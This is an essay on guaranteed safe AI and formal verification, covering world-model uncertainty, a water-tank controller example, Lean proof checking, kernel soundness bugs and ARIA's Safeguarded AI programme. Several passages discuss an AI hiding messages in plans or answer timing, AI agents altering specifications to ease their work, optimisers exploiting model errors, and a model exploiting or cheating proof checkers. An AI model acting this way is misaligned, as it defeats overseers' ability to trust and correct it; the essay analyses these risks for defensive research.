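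In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call for proofs that extend down to the physics of the hardware, so that every sensor and chip is guaranteed either to meet its specification or to reveal tampering. They also consider proof the only reliable way to control an AI much more intelligent than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes their proposal as one of several and accepts weaker guarantees, such as a limit on the probability of harm.

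### Uncertainty in the world model

A model of a real plant has to account for uncertainty. *Bayesian* uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities, such as a 5% chance that a pump fails this year. When nobody can defend a particular probability, the uncertainty is *Knightian*, after the economist Frank Knight. For Knightian uncertainty, the model lists the possibilities, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

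Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the second approach for human behaviour. Nobody can predict when each household in the town will run a bath, so the model can allow any demand from zero up to the most the pipes can carry. The verifier can then check the controller against that whole range.

The model may still be wrong. Suppose the world departs from it with probability at most ε at each step. A controller that is safe in the model then has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of staying safe in reality for n steps. If ε is one in 10,000 and the controller acts once a minute, this lower bound is 87% for a day but only 36% for a week. The engineer could let the guarantee expire every day and require a new one, but that helps only if someone also checks the model against the latest readings.

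The value of ε also has to hold for the plant as the new controller will run it. A figure based on years of cautious human operation may be far too low for a planner that keeps choosing situations where the model is wrong, as planners sometimes do with learned simulators.

### A tank that must not overflow

A small example shows both what a proof achieves and where it can fail. Let x be the water level in a tank. At each step the controller changes the level by u, which can be any number from −1 to 1, and rain and other inflows add an amount w. The next level is therefore

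x + u + w.

According to the world model, w always lies between 0 and 0.2. The specification requires the level to stay at or below 10. A gate in front of the pump lets through only those values of u for which

x + u + 0.2 ≤ 10.

Since w is at most 0.2, the next level x + u + w is at most x + u + 0.2, which the gate keeps at or below 10. A tank that starts at or below 10 therefore stays there after one step, and the same argument applies to every later step. The gate always allows at least one action, because even from a full tank, u = −1 leads to a level of at most 9.2. The argument doesn't depend on how the controller chooses u, so the guarantee holds whether the controller is careless, brilliant or hostile.

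Now suppose the utility wants as much water in reserve as possible, and the controller maximises the level. Once the tank is nearly full, the controller picks the largest u that the gate allows, 9.8 − x, which brings the level to 9.8 before the inflow arrives. If the true inflow is 0.3, the tank ends up at 10.1. At the next step the controller lowers the level to 9.8 again, and the inflow takes it back to 10.1. The tank breaks the rule at every step, although the proof contains no mistake.

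The same error in the model would matter much less with a controller that wasn't maximising anything. If the level before the inflow were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 9.8, an inflow of 0.3 would take it past 10 only about 1% of the time, compared with every time under the maximising controller.

The gate makes it useless to search for a value of u that breaks the rule inside the model. The search instead puts pressure on the assumption that the inflow never exceeds 0.2. If that figure is wrong, a controller can cause harm without any information about the error, because the highest permitted level is also the one at which the error does harm. A planner with a more accurate model of the local weather than the engineer's could exploit the error deliberately, and the gate would treat both controllers the same way.

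The engineer can widen the margin. If the model allows an inflow of up to 0.5, the controller fills the tank only to 9.5 before the inflow, and a true inflow of 0.3 does not make it overflow. The utility stores 0.3 units less water as a result. But a model can be too cautious to support any guarantee. If the worst inflow in the model is greater than 1, water could arrive faster than the controller can remove it, and no rule can guarantee that the tank never overflows.

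### Gaps in the specification

The tank's specification is also incomplete. It sets no minimum level, so a controller rewarded for saving electricity could let the town run out of water without breaking the rule. Adding a minimum is easy, but requiring that the water be safe to drink is harder, and the utility might use a chlorine reading as a stand-in for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it, so a stronger planner needs a more accurate specification.

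They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve this pressure. A system can fully meet a rule that the water level must stay at or below 10, but it can always do more to make the water as clean as possible. This requirement helps, but the pressure in the tank example came from a separate goal, to store as much water as possible, so the engineer must know what the controller is maximising as well as what it must avoid.

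It can be easier to write rules for a whole system than for its parts. People can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can state formally what it means for the car's camera to recognise one. Similarly, a utility could set limits on the water leaving the plant without defining correct behaviour for every component.

AI can also help write specifications. It can criticise a draft, or find a situation that one draft allows and another forbids. The engineer then decides which draft is right. The engineer has to make that decision independently, because an AI that writes both the program and its specification may make the same mistake in both, as happened with the workpiece machine in Kim and colleagues' study.

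### Where verified software has failed

Software should be the easiest thing to model, because people write the rules it follows. Yet verified programs have failed, often because their proofs relied on false assumptions.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most occurred where verified code interacted with unverified code, such as in exchanging messages with the network. The rest were in the specifications and verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

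More recent cases involve the specification itself. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and the third was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software is a consultancy in a public dispute with libcrux's developer, CE Labs, which had written shortly before the report that no bugs had been found in the verified code.

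A specification can also be correct but cover too little. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses a method that turns a project's existing crash tests into theorems, which AI agents then prove. If a test opens a resource, reads from it once and closes it, the theorem guarantees only that this sequence of steps won't crash the program. It doesn't cover a user who reads twice. *Pre-QED* argues that AI has made proofs so easy to produce that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove. It also argues that calling such a program "verified" can give false confidence.

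AI agents might also change the specification to make their own work easier. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified software without human code review. Its approach therefore protects the specifications and treats every agent as untrusted by default. People still have to trust the specifications, the compilers, the proof-checking kernels and a few programs that read input files.

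### The Signal verification

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced the most ambitious example so far of AI-written proofs about widely used software. Its agents worked on the code behind the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and other apps. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). By comparison, *Pre-QED* notes that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years.

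Researchers and AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The models then wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and picked out about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, this work used the compiled program rather than its source code. The proofs therefore cover the instructions that a processor runs, and nobody has to trust the compiler. About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the instructions match it.

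Libnanews' *Signal* describes the limits of the result. The proofs cover how two people set up a secure connection and how their encryption keys change as they exchange messages. They show that messages stay confidential, that people can authenticate each other, and that some protection remains after certain kinds of break-in. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. They also assume that the basic cryptographic operations work, and they don't cover the apps or the phones. Tom's Hardware points out that if somebody added code to the Signal app that copied messages, the proofs probably wouldn't reveal it.

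The researchers also tested whether their specifications distinguished good code from bad. They put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. This shows that the specifications exclude those two bugs, but not that they exclude flaws nobody has thought of. The engineer could run the same test for the water plant by adding known faults to a pump program and checking that the proof then fails.

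Google DeepMind's team spent more effort on specifications than on proofs. Even a much-studied protocol can be hard to specify in full. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) is the first formal analysis to cover all the features of the part of Signal that changes the keys, including its handling of messages that arrive out of order. Billions of people were already using that part of Signal when the analysis was published.

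Most software would be harder to verify this quickly. Signal has public documentation, and earlier verification by the Signal Foundation helped speed up the analysis, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. A utility with decades-old controllers and no source code would start with much less. Swarat Chaudhuri, a Google DeepMind researcher, sees "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. In a separate effort called Signal Shot, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation aims to verify the protocol and its source code with Signal and the developers of Lean (Lean FRO, 2026).

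### Whether anyone can model the physical world

A water plant also depends on weather, microbes and people, none of which has a written set of rules. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues that guaranteed safe AI merely moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

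Andrew Dickson, who wrote a long critique of the approach, makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers verified software that helped it land, which ruled out certain bugs but guaranteed nothing about the landing. In one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that prediction is correct, a proof can rely on it without anyone measuring every detail of the starting conditions. Ammann calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't.

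Hatfield-Dodds answered that it was "risible" to claim that people could build such models and still prove anything useful with them. The disagreement can be seen in the tank example, where the inflow range has to be wide enough to include every real inflow but narrow enough for the controller to handle. If all the water enters through one pipe, the pipe's capacity is a defensible upper limit. Nobody has a comparable limit for how a new microbe might behave in the town's water.

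Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough world model must be possible too. But a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might follow, while the AI has to predict only the one it does follow. The AI's own predictions may also come from a network that nobody can audit.

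They also point out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps the engineer, who can then measure the inflow, but it doesn't make the figure of 0.2 any more accurate.

### Biology, people and language

Critics most often cite Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should run only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds estimated that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating an entire human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

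Ammann thinks a guarantee needs much less. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. Ammann accepts that the full system is beyond current abilities. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and it would miss harms that don't depend on a virus entering cells by itself. Dickson mentions one, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence into human cells.

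Commenting on Ammann's essay, Omohundro gave a simpler answer. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This is much more practical, but it proves less than the 2023 paper described, which was designs that were provably safe for humans. With a list, safety also depends on the board's judgement, which the proof doesn't check, and nobody can use a new sequence until the board has reviewed it.

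The two sides largely agree about language. Dickson observes that a chatbot's developer can't know whether someone will post an answer on social media or put it in a political speech, and that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. Ammann accepts that formal guarantees are a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Problems involving large groups are sometimes easier, because individual differences average out.

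This matters for the water plant because people read the AI's plans. A schedule could satisfy every limit on pumps and tanks and also carry a hidden message, or be written to influence the engineer. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or refuse, so it conveys at most one bit of information. Few engineering problems have a single solution, but a weaker requirement could limit how many solutions the AI can choose from. An AI that picks one of 16 acceptable schedules each day can convey at most four bits through that choice. One commenter noted that the AI could also send information through the time it takes to answer.

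### Monitoring the assumptions

Ammann also proposes watching the plant while the AI runs it. A monitor compares each reading with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup if they don't match. The verifier then only has to prove that, for the next few steps, the plant will stay in a condition from which the backup can recover, which is easier than proving that the AI will be safe forever.

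Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they already had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but a monitor is useful alongside a conditional guarantee, because the proof identifies which assumptions matter and the monitor checks them.

In the tank example, though, a monitor alone would act too late. The maximising controller fills the tank to 9.8, so the first inflow of 0.3 takes the level past 10 before the monitor can react. Suppose the gate instead enforces a limit of 9.5, using the same model. The controller then stops at 9.3, and the inflow takes the level to 9.6. The model had ruled out that level, so the monitor switches to the backup, which drains the tank at full speed to 8.9, even with another inflow of 0.3. The margin of 0.5 gives the monitor time to react, provided that no single inflow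 exceeds 0.7 and the level sensor is accurate. Those two conditions and the backup then belong to the trusted base.

A monitor can only check what the plant measures, so it would miss slow, unmeasured damage such as pipes weakened by pressure surges.

### What each side concedes

Some of the dispute is about what problems the method is meant to solve. Hatfield-Dodds objects that large neural networks have far too many parameters for formal tools to analyse. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI checks the network's proposed outputs without analysing the network itself.

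Ammann claims that the approach can work in domains that science understands well and that aren't dominated by chaos, such as electricity grids, supply chains and parts of research and development. Ammann excludes chatbots and individual behaviour, and also excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physics, because these could act in ways that no existing model covers. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Dickson expects verified code to be valuable in power plants and water treatment, but doesn't expect it to guarantee how the plants themselves behave.

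Both sides would therefore support a proof that the pump program never sends a speed above its limit, but they would disagree about a proof that the tank never overflows. Ammann's case for the overflow proof is fairly strong, because the physics is simple and the plant can measure the inflow, but it would be much weaker for a proof that nobody in the town will fall ill.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that supporters choose well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, then cite the dangers of general AI to show that it is important. Ammann answers that the benefits of many narrow uses add up, because verified software and better-protected infrastructure would leave a rogue AI, or a person using one, with fewer ways to do damage. That is a good reason to fund the work, but the guarantee would still largely not cover an AI that talks to people and writes open-ended plans.

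Dickson and Ammann also disagreed about timing. Dickson accepted that AI would help write proofs, but expected it to help substantially with models and specifications only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expected much earlier systems to help experts write models, with people auditing the result. The Signal project supports Ammann's view on software, since AI models helped write its specifications, but it provides little evidence about biology or the physical world.

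### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through *gatekeepers*, systems that verify an AI's output before letting it affect the world.

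In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme was dropping its machine-learning track. Applicants had been competing to form a team that would develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper method. General models had improved so quickly over the previous year that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. The programme turned instead to mathematical tools that such models could use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure, including water systems, that now connects over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

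By May 2026 Ammann was directing the programme and had written in a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It moved £18 million from machine learning to tools and made cybersecurity its first area of application. There is some evidence that verification works in cybersecurity. In an earlier US military programme, verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems such as a helicopter.

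This is a retreat from the original political aim, because a verified firewall protects a water plant from outside attackers but doesn't require anyone to put a gatekeeper in front of a powerful AI. The thesis also accepts much of the critics' view of where the technical difficulty lies. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions, examine unusual cases and notice when a running system departs from its model. It is due to finish at the end of 2027, and its possible later applications include operating water and wastewater plants.

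## Requiring a proof and checking it

Once the engineer has a world model and a specification, the utility can ask for a proof with every program it receives. A powerful AI may have to search for a long time to find the proof, but a small program can check it step by step, in the same way no matter who wrote it.

A perfect proof checker would never accept an invalid proof, so a long search would be no more dangerous than a short one. But real checkers are programs written by people and AI systems, and in 2026 AI became good at finding bugs in these programs.

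### Code that comes with a proof

The computer scientist George Necula described the basic arrangement in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), a paper on how to safely run a program from a stranger.

The user of the program first publishes a rule, for instance that a pump's speed must never exceed 80% of its maximum. The user also has a tool that reads a program and derives a formula from it. If the formula is true, the program obeys the rule. Suppose a program takes a requested speed r and sends the pump whichever is smaller, r or 80. The formula is then

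min(r, 80) ≤ 80 for every r.

The program's producer proves this and sends the proof with the program. The user's tool derives the formula again from the program it received, and a small checker goes through the proof. If someone has changed the 80 in the program to 120, the formula becomes min(r, 120) ≤ 80. That is false when r is 100, so no valid proof of it exists. Changing the proof doesn't help an attacker, because the altered proof either still proves the formula or fails the check.

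The user has to trust the rule, the tool that derives the formula and the checker, but not the producer or the method that found the proof. In a 1996 experiment, Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to packet filters, small programs that pick out network messages inside an operating system. Checking each proof took a few milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed with no further safety checks.

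For many years, the difficulty was producing the proofs. People could automate proofs of simple rules about memory, but anything more ambitious took years of expert work. AI has removed much of that work, most visibly in mathematics.

### How people check a Lean proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software normally does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean does this with its *kernel*, the small core of a proof assistant that checks whether a proof is valid.

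A careful check of an AI's proof goes as follows.

1. A person writes the theorem's statement, or reads one that somebody else wrote, along with the definitions it uses. The statement goes into a separate "challenge" file with the proof left blank.
2. Lean compiles the AI's files in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment. This matters because Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean is reading them, and these can change the meaning of later lines or write to the disk.
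3. Another program exports the finished proof as inert data, a long list of definitions, theorems and proof steps that contains nothing for a computer to execute.
4. A tool named Comparator matches the export against the challenge. It confirms that the theorem and its definitions are the same, and that the proof uses only permitted *axioms*, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three.
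5. Several kernels, written by different people, recheck every step in the export.

A kernel can't replace the fourth step, because it checks only that a proof establishes some statement. An AI could define "RiemannHypothesis" to mean that 1 + 1 = 2 and prove it, and every kernel would correctly accept the proof. Comparator would reject the result because the definition doesn't match the one in the challenge.

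### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

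The mathematicians who checked it didn't try. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. (Mathlib is Lean's community-maintained library of mathematics.) The certification uses four criteria from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

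Only the first of these required people to read any mathematics. In words, the statement is:

For every complex number s other than 1 and the negative even integers, if ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2.

A reader has to check each clause. The hypothesis doesn't concern the negative even numbers, which mathematicians already knew were zeros. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. The reader also has to check Mathlib's definition of ζ and the definitions it depends on.

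Specialists had done this work beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. Their project also used the new library to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... contains infinitely many primes. A serious mistake in the underlying definitions would probably have interfered with that second proof.

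*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) logs the results of computer checks on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definition of ζ. The exported proof was 62 gigabytes. An independent kernel, nanoda, accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, accepted it after just over three minutes on 64. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, by the next day dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file, and Lean's official kernel and several other checkers had accepted it.

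The versions of con-leche and a related kernel, con-ron, that came with Lean at the time did not accept the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition. Refusing a valid proof causes delay, but it is safer than accepting an invalid one. However, people might be tempted to keep modifying a checker until it accepts a particular proof, and every modification could introduce a bug.

Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, who ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo, also used Claude Code. This resembles the pump program, where the model under test had helped write the testing software. But the checks here depend much less on Claude, because Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, the official kernel is older than the proof, and anyone can download the export and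 run a checker of their choice.

The certification shows that the theorem is true without explaining why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, was still unfinished two days after the release. The guide reduced the hypothesis to 13 others and proved none of them outright. A version of the formal proof with only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. It also passed the checks and may be easier to study. Similarly, an engineer who receives a machine-checked proof about a control program can rely on the theorem without knowing how the proof works, provided the theorem establishes the property the utility needs.

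### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. Around 45% of them, or roughly 325, came with Lean code, according to Xena. OpenAI warned that results without Lean code could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

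This is only weak evidence that the Lean code worked. If errors were equally common in both groups, all three faulty papers would be among the 55% without code about 17% of the time (0.55³). If the three share a single error, the chance is 55%.

The main reason to trust the other papers is that a kernel can check them, but that check is only part of the procedure. Xena notes that as of mid-November nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs. Reading the statements is the slow part. The Riemann proof had 17 million lines, but people could certify it in a day because experts had already examined its statement. Some 325 papers contain at least one statement each, many about specialised objects with new definitions. If an expert needs an hour per statement, reading them all takes eight weeks of full-time work, however short the proofs are.

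A utility would face the same burden. It could automatically check the proofs for thousands of pump programs against one carefully written rule, but if each program came with its own rule, people would have to read every rule.

### Bugs in proof checkers

A *soundness bug* lets a proof assistant accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to make every guarantee unreliable, because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, if someone can prove that 0 = 1, then they can prove that any water level x is 0, because x = x × 1 = x × 0 = 0. They can therefore prove that no tank ever overflows, even if one does.

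In March 2026 a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 searched for these bugs and found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, an older proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. That result stopped being good evidence for Lean on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof had no gaps, and Lean's official kernel accepted it.

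The disproof was a deliberate demonstration. Kumar had found the bug with AI assistance and used it to publicise a new company. The company's products use Candle, a proof checker that Kumar helped write and that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Human reviewers and Claude could both tell that the disproof was cheating. The disproof shows that AI can help someone exploit a proof checker, but it isn't a case of an AI choosing to cheat when asked for a real proof.

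According to the Lean developers' account, quoted in skybrian's online summary in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the official kernel skipped a check on one complicated kind of definition. Lean's ordinary input system would have caught the mistake, but the proof bypassed that system. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

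The proof had also passed a week-old copy of nanoda. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the report about the official kernel. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling such definitions was translated from the official code.

Some bugs lie outside the kernel. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Trail of Bits, a security company, describes a tiny false proof that it made after reviewing Lean's code with GPT-5.6. For one text-handling function, Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different answers, which is a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the more dangerous part within about three hours and the rest within five days. Even before the fix, anyone following the full procedure would have rejected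 this proof, because it relied on an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and Comparator can be set to permit only the standard three.

More bugs turned up in August. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel, its other checkers and other proof assistants. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. That is reassuring about the models so far, but it is weak evidence about a model that has trained for a long time against a proof checker.

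### Why several kernels help

People who want more assurance can check a proof with several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has versions in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is a strong argument when errors are accidental.

Checking a proof with several kernels is weaker protection against a determined search, as the Collatz case shows. The two bugs were unrelated, but one proof exploited both by placing something that nanoda wrongly accepted where the official kernel failed to inspect it. The engineer facing a search that can combine bugs like this should ask how likely it is that every kernel has an exploitable bug at the same time.

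Suppose each kernel has a 20% chance of containing an undiscovered bug of this kind. If the bugs are independent, the chance that all three kernels have one is 0.8%. If one of the three is a translation of another and shares its bugs, the chance rises to 4%. Adding a fourth kernel copied from the first would not lower the chance. The 20% is only illustrative, but the calculation shows that the engineer should count separate designs, and that keeping each kernel up to date matters as much as adding another.

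Adding kernels makes an attack harder because the attacker needs a bug in every kernel and a single proof that exploits all of those bugs. Such a proof may not exist even when every kernel has a bug, since each bug restricts what the proof can look like. Breitner and others have encouraged people to write more kernels, and a public comparison site now lists 36 checkers for Lean.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

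A better remedy is a kernel that comes with a proof that it never accepts a falsehood. Breitner's first attempt, begun on 30 July, was a checker that justified each of its steps separately in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. It could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. The next attempt, con-leche, needs only one proof, about the checker itself.

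According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), that proof establishes that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts can be interpreted as statements about sets in a way that makes every theorem true. A contradiction can't be true under any interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, so users don't have to give up speed for the extra safety.

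The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, which mathematicians believe but can't prove without assuming something stronger. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel might have let a faulty proof through. This would cause harm only if con-leche also contained a real mistake at the point where its proof was faulty, and a false theorem got through because of it. The guarantee also assumes that the computer runs con-leche as written, which depends on Lean's compiler, the supporting software and the hardware.

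To guard against bugs in Lean's compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so de Moura recommends checking a proof with both kernels. However, both rely on the same consistency proof, so using both doesn't protect against an error in that proof. Also checking with a separately designed kernel, such as nanoda, gives some protection against such an error.

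Lean now includes a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others, including both verified ones. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when the computer's memory becomes corrupted, whereas an ordinary program might continue and return a wrong answer.

These changes make the kernel much less likely to accept an invalid proof than it was in July. Someone who wants to get a bad pump program past the engineer's check would now do better to look for a weakness outside the kernel, most obviously in the theorem.

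### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

A kernel can't check whether a theorem expresses what people meant. Suppose the utility asks for a proof that a schedule never draws more water than the reserve holds. The engineer writes the amounts as natural numbers of litres and requires the reserve minus the day's demand to be at least zero. Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) can't be negative, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0, as in 300 − 500 = 0. Every schedule therefore meets the requirement, including one that leaves the town 200 litres short.

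A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other. If one line of the world model limits the inflow to 0.2 or less and a much later line requires it to be 0.3 or more, no inflow satisfies both. It is then possible to prove both that the tank never overflows and that it always does.

A search for proofs is likely to exploit mistakes in a theorem's statement, since the flawed version is often far easier to prove than the intended one. Mistakes that make the theorem false are less dangerous, because then no valid proof exists and someone will eventually ask why. If the statement of the Riemann hypothesis had failed to exclude −2, nobody could have proved it. If it had excluded too many numbers, a proof might have been easy but worthless. A very short proof of a hard requirement is therefore a reason for the engineer to suspect a mistake in the statement.

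Mathematicians have come across doubtful formal statements in practice. The Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, includes a January exchange about someone who had announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The person was using a formal statement from a public collection. Tomas Skrivan looked up the statement and thought it was wrong, and remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated. Among other details, Skrivan pointed out that the statement made the time for which a solution lasts a finite number. The real problem asks about all future time, and mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short while.

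It helps when authors say which formal statements are unfinished. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* provides formal statements of the seven problems with million-dollar prizes, and it marks its version of the Hodge conjecture as incomplete and not a valid target for a proof.

A formal proof can also differ from the written one. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 with a Lean proof. Four weeks later, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result probably still holds, but readers who took the Lean check as confirmation of the paper's argument were mistaken.

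A sharper dispute concerns OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in the mathematical sense and described this as part of another prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects to that description, arguing that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. The official problem statement excludes this form, in which a general argument shows that a series of approximations has some limit but doesn't establish the limit's important properties. The dispute is about what the theorem means, so checking the proof with more kernels can't settle it.

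How much people have to read depends on the definitions the statement relies on. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude produced a formal proof of it in August 2026, and Anthropic reports that the only Lean its staff wrote was the one-line statement. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the proof has 13 million lines and 30,300 intermediate theorems. A reader can ignore all of them because the statement uses only school arithmetic. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis also needs the zeta function, and a statement about Yang–Mills theory needs a great deal of mathematical physics.

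The pump rule is nearly as simple as Fermat's equation, since it involves only a speed and a limit. The plant-wide requirement would be more like the physics, because it would need many definitions of tanks, pipes and demand that no outside community has examined.

Several tests can expose a bad statement before anyone relies on it. The engineer can ask for one example that satisfies all the assumptions, to show that they don't contradict each other. People can use the definitions to prove simple facts they already know, such as that a reserve of 300 litres can't meet a demand of 500. The litre example would fail that test. It would also fail the Signal researchers' test, which is to put known faults back in and confirm that the proof then fails. If two people write the statement separately, a proof assistant can check whether the versions are equivalent, although both may have overlooked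 the same thing.

### A bet on 48 hours

In 2026 two specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed proof would get past both human experts and the software checking it. One works in computer security and formal methods, and the other is a programmer who reviews the code that extends Lean.

The security specialist wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-written Lean proof that passes Comparator and attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, but whose flaw is discovered only after 48 hours or more. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Both sides agreed that this outcome would be a sign of serious misalignment in the model and an urgent reason to strengthen Lean.

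They also expected more soundness bugs and thought some capable model would cheat, but they disagreed about how long the cheating would go unnoticed.

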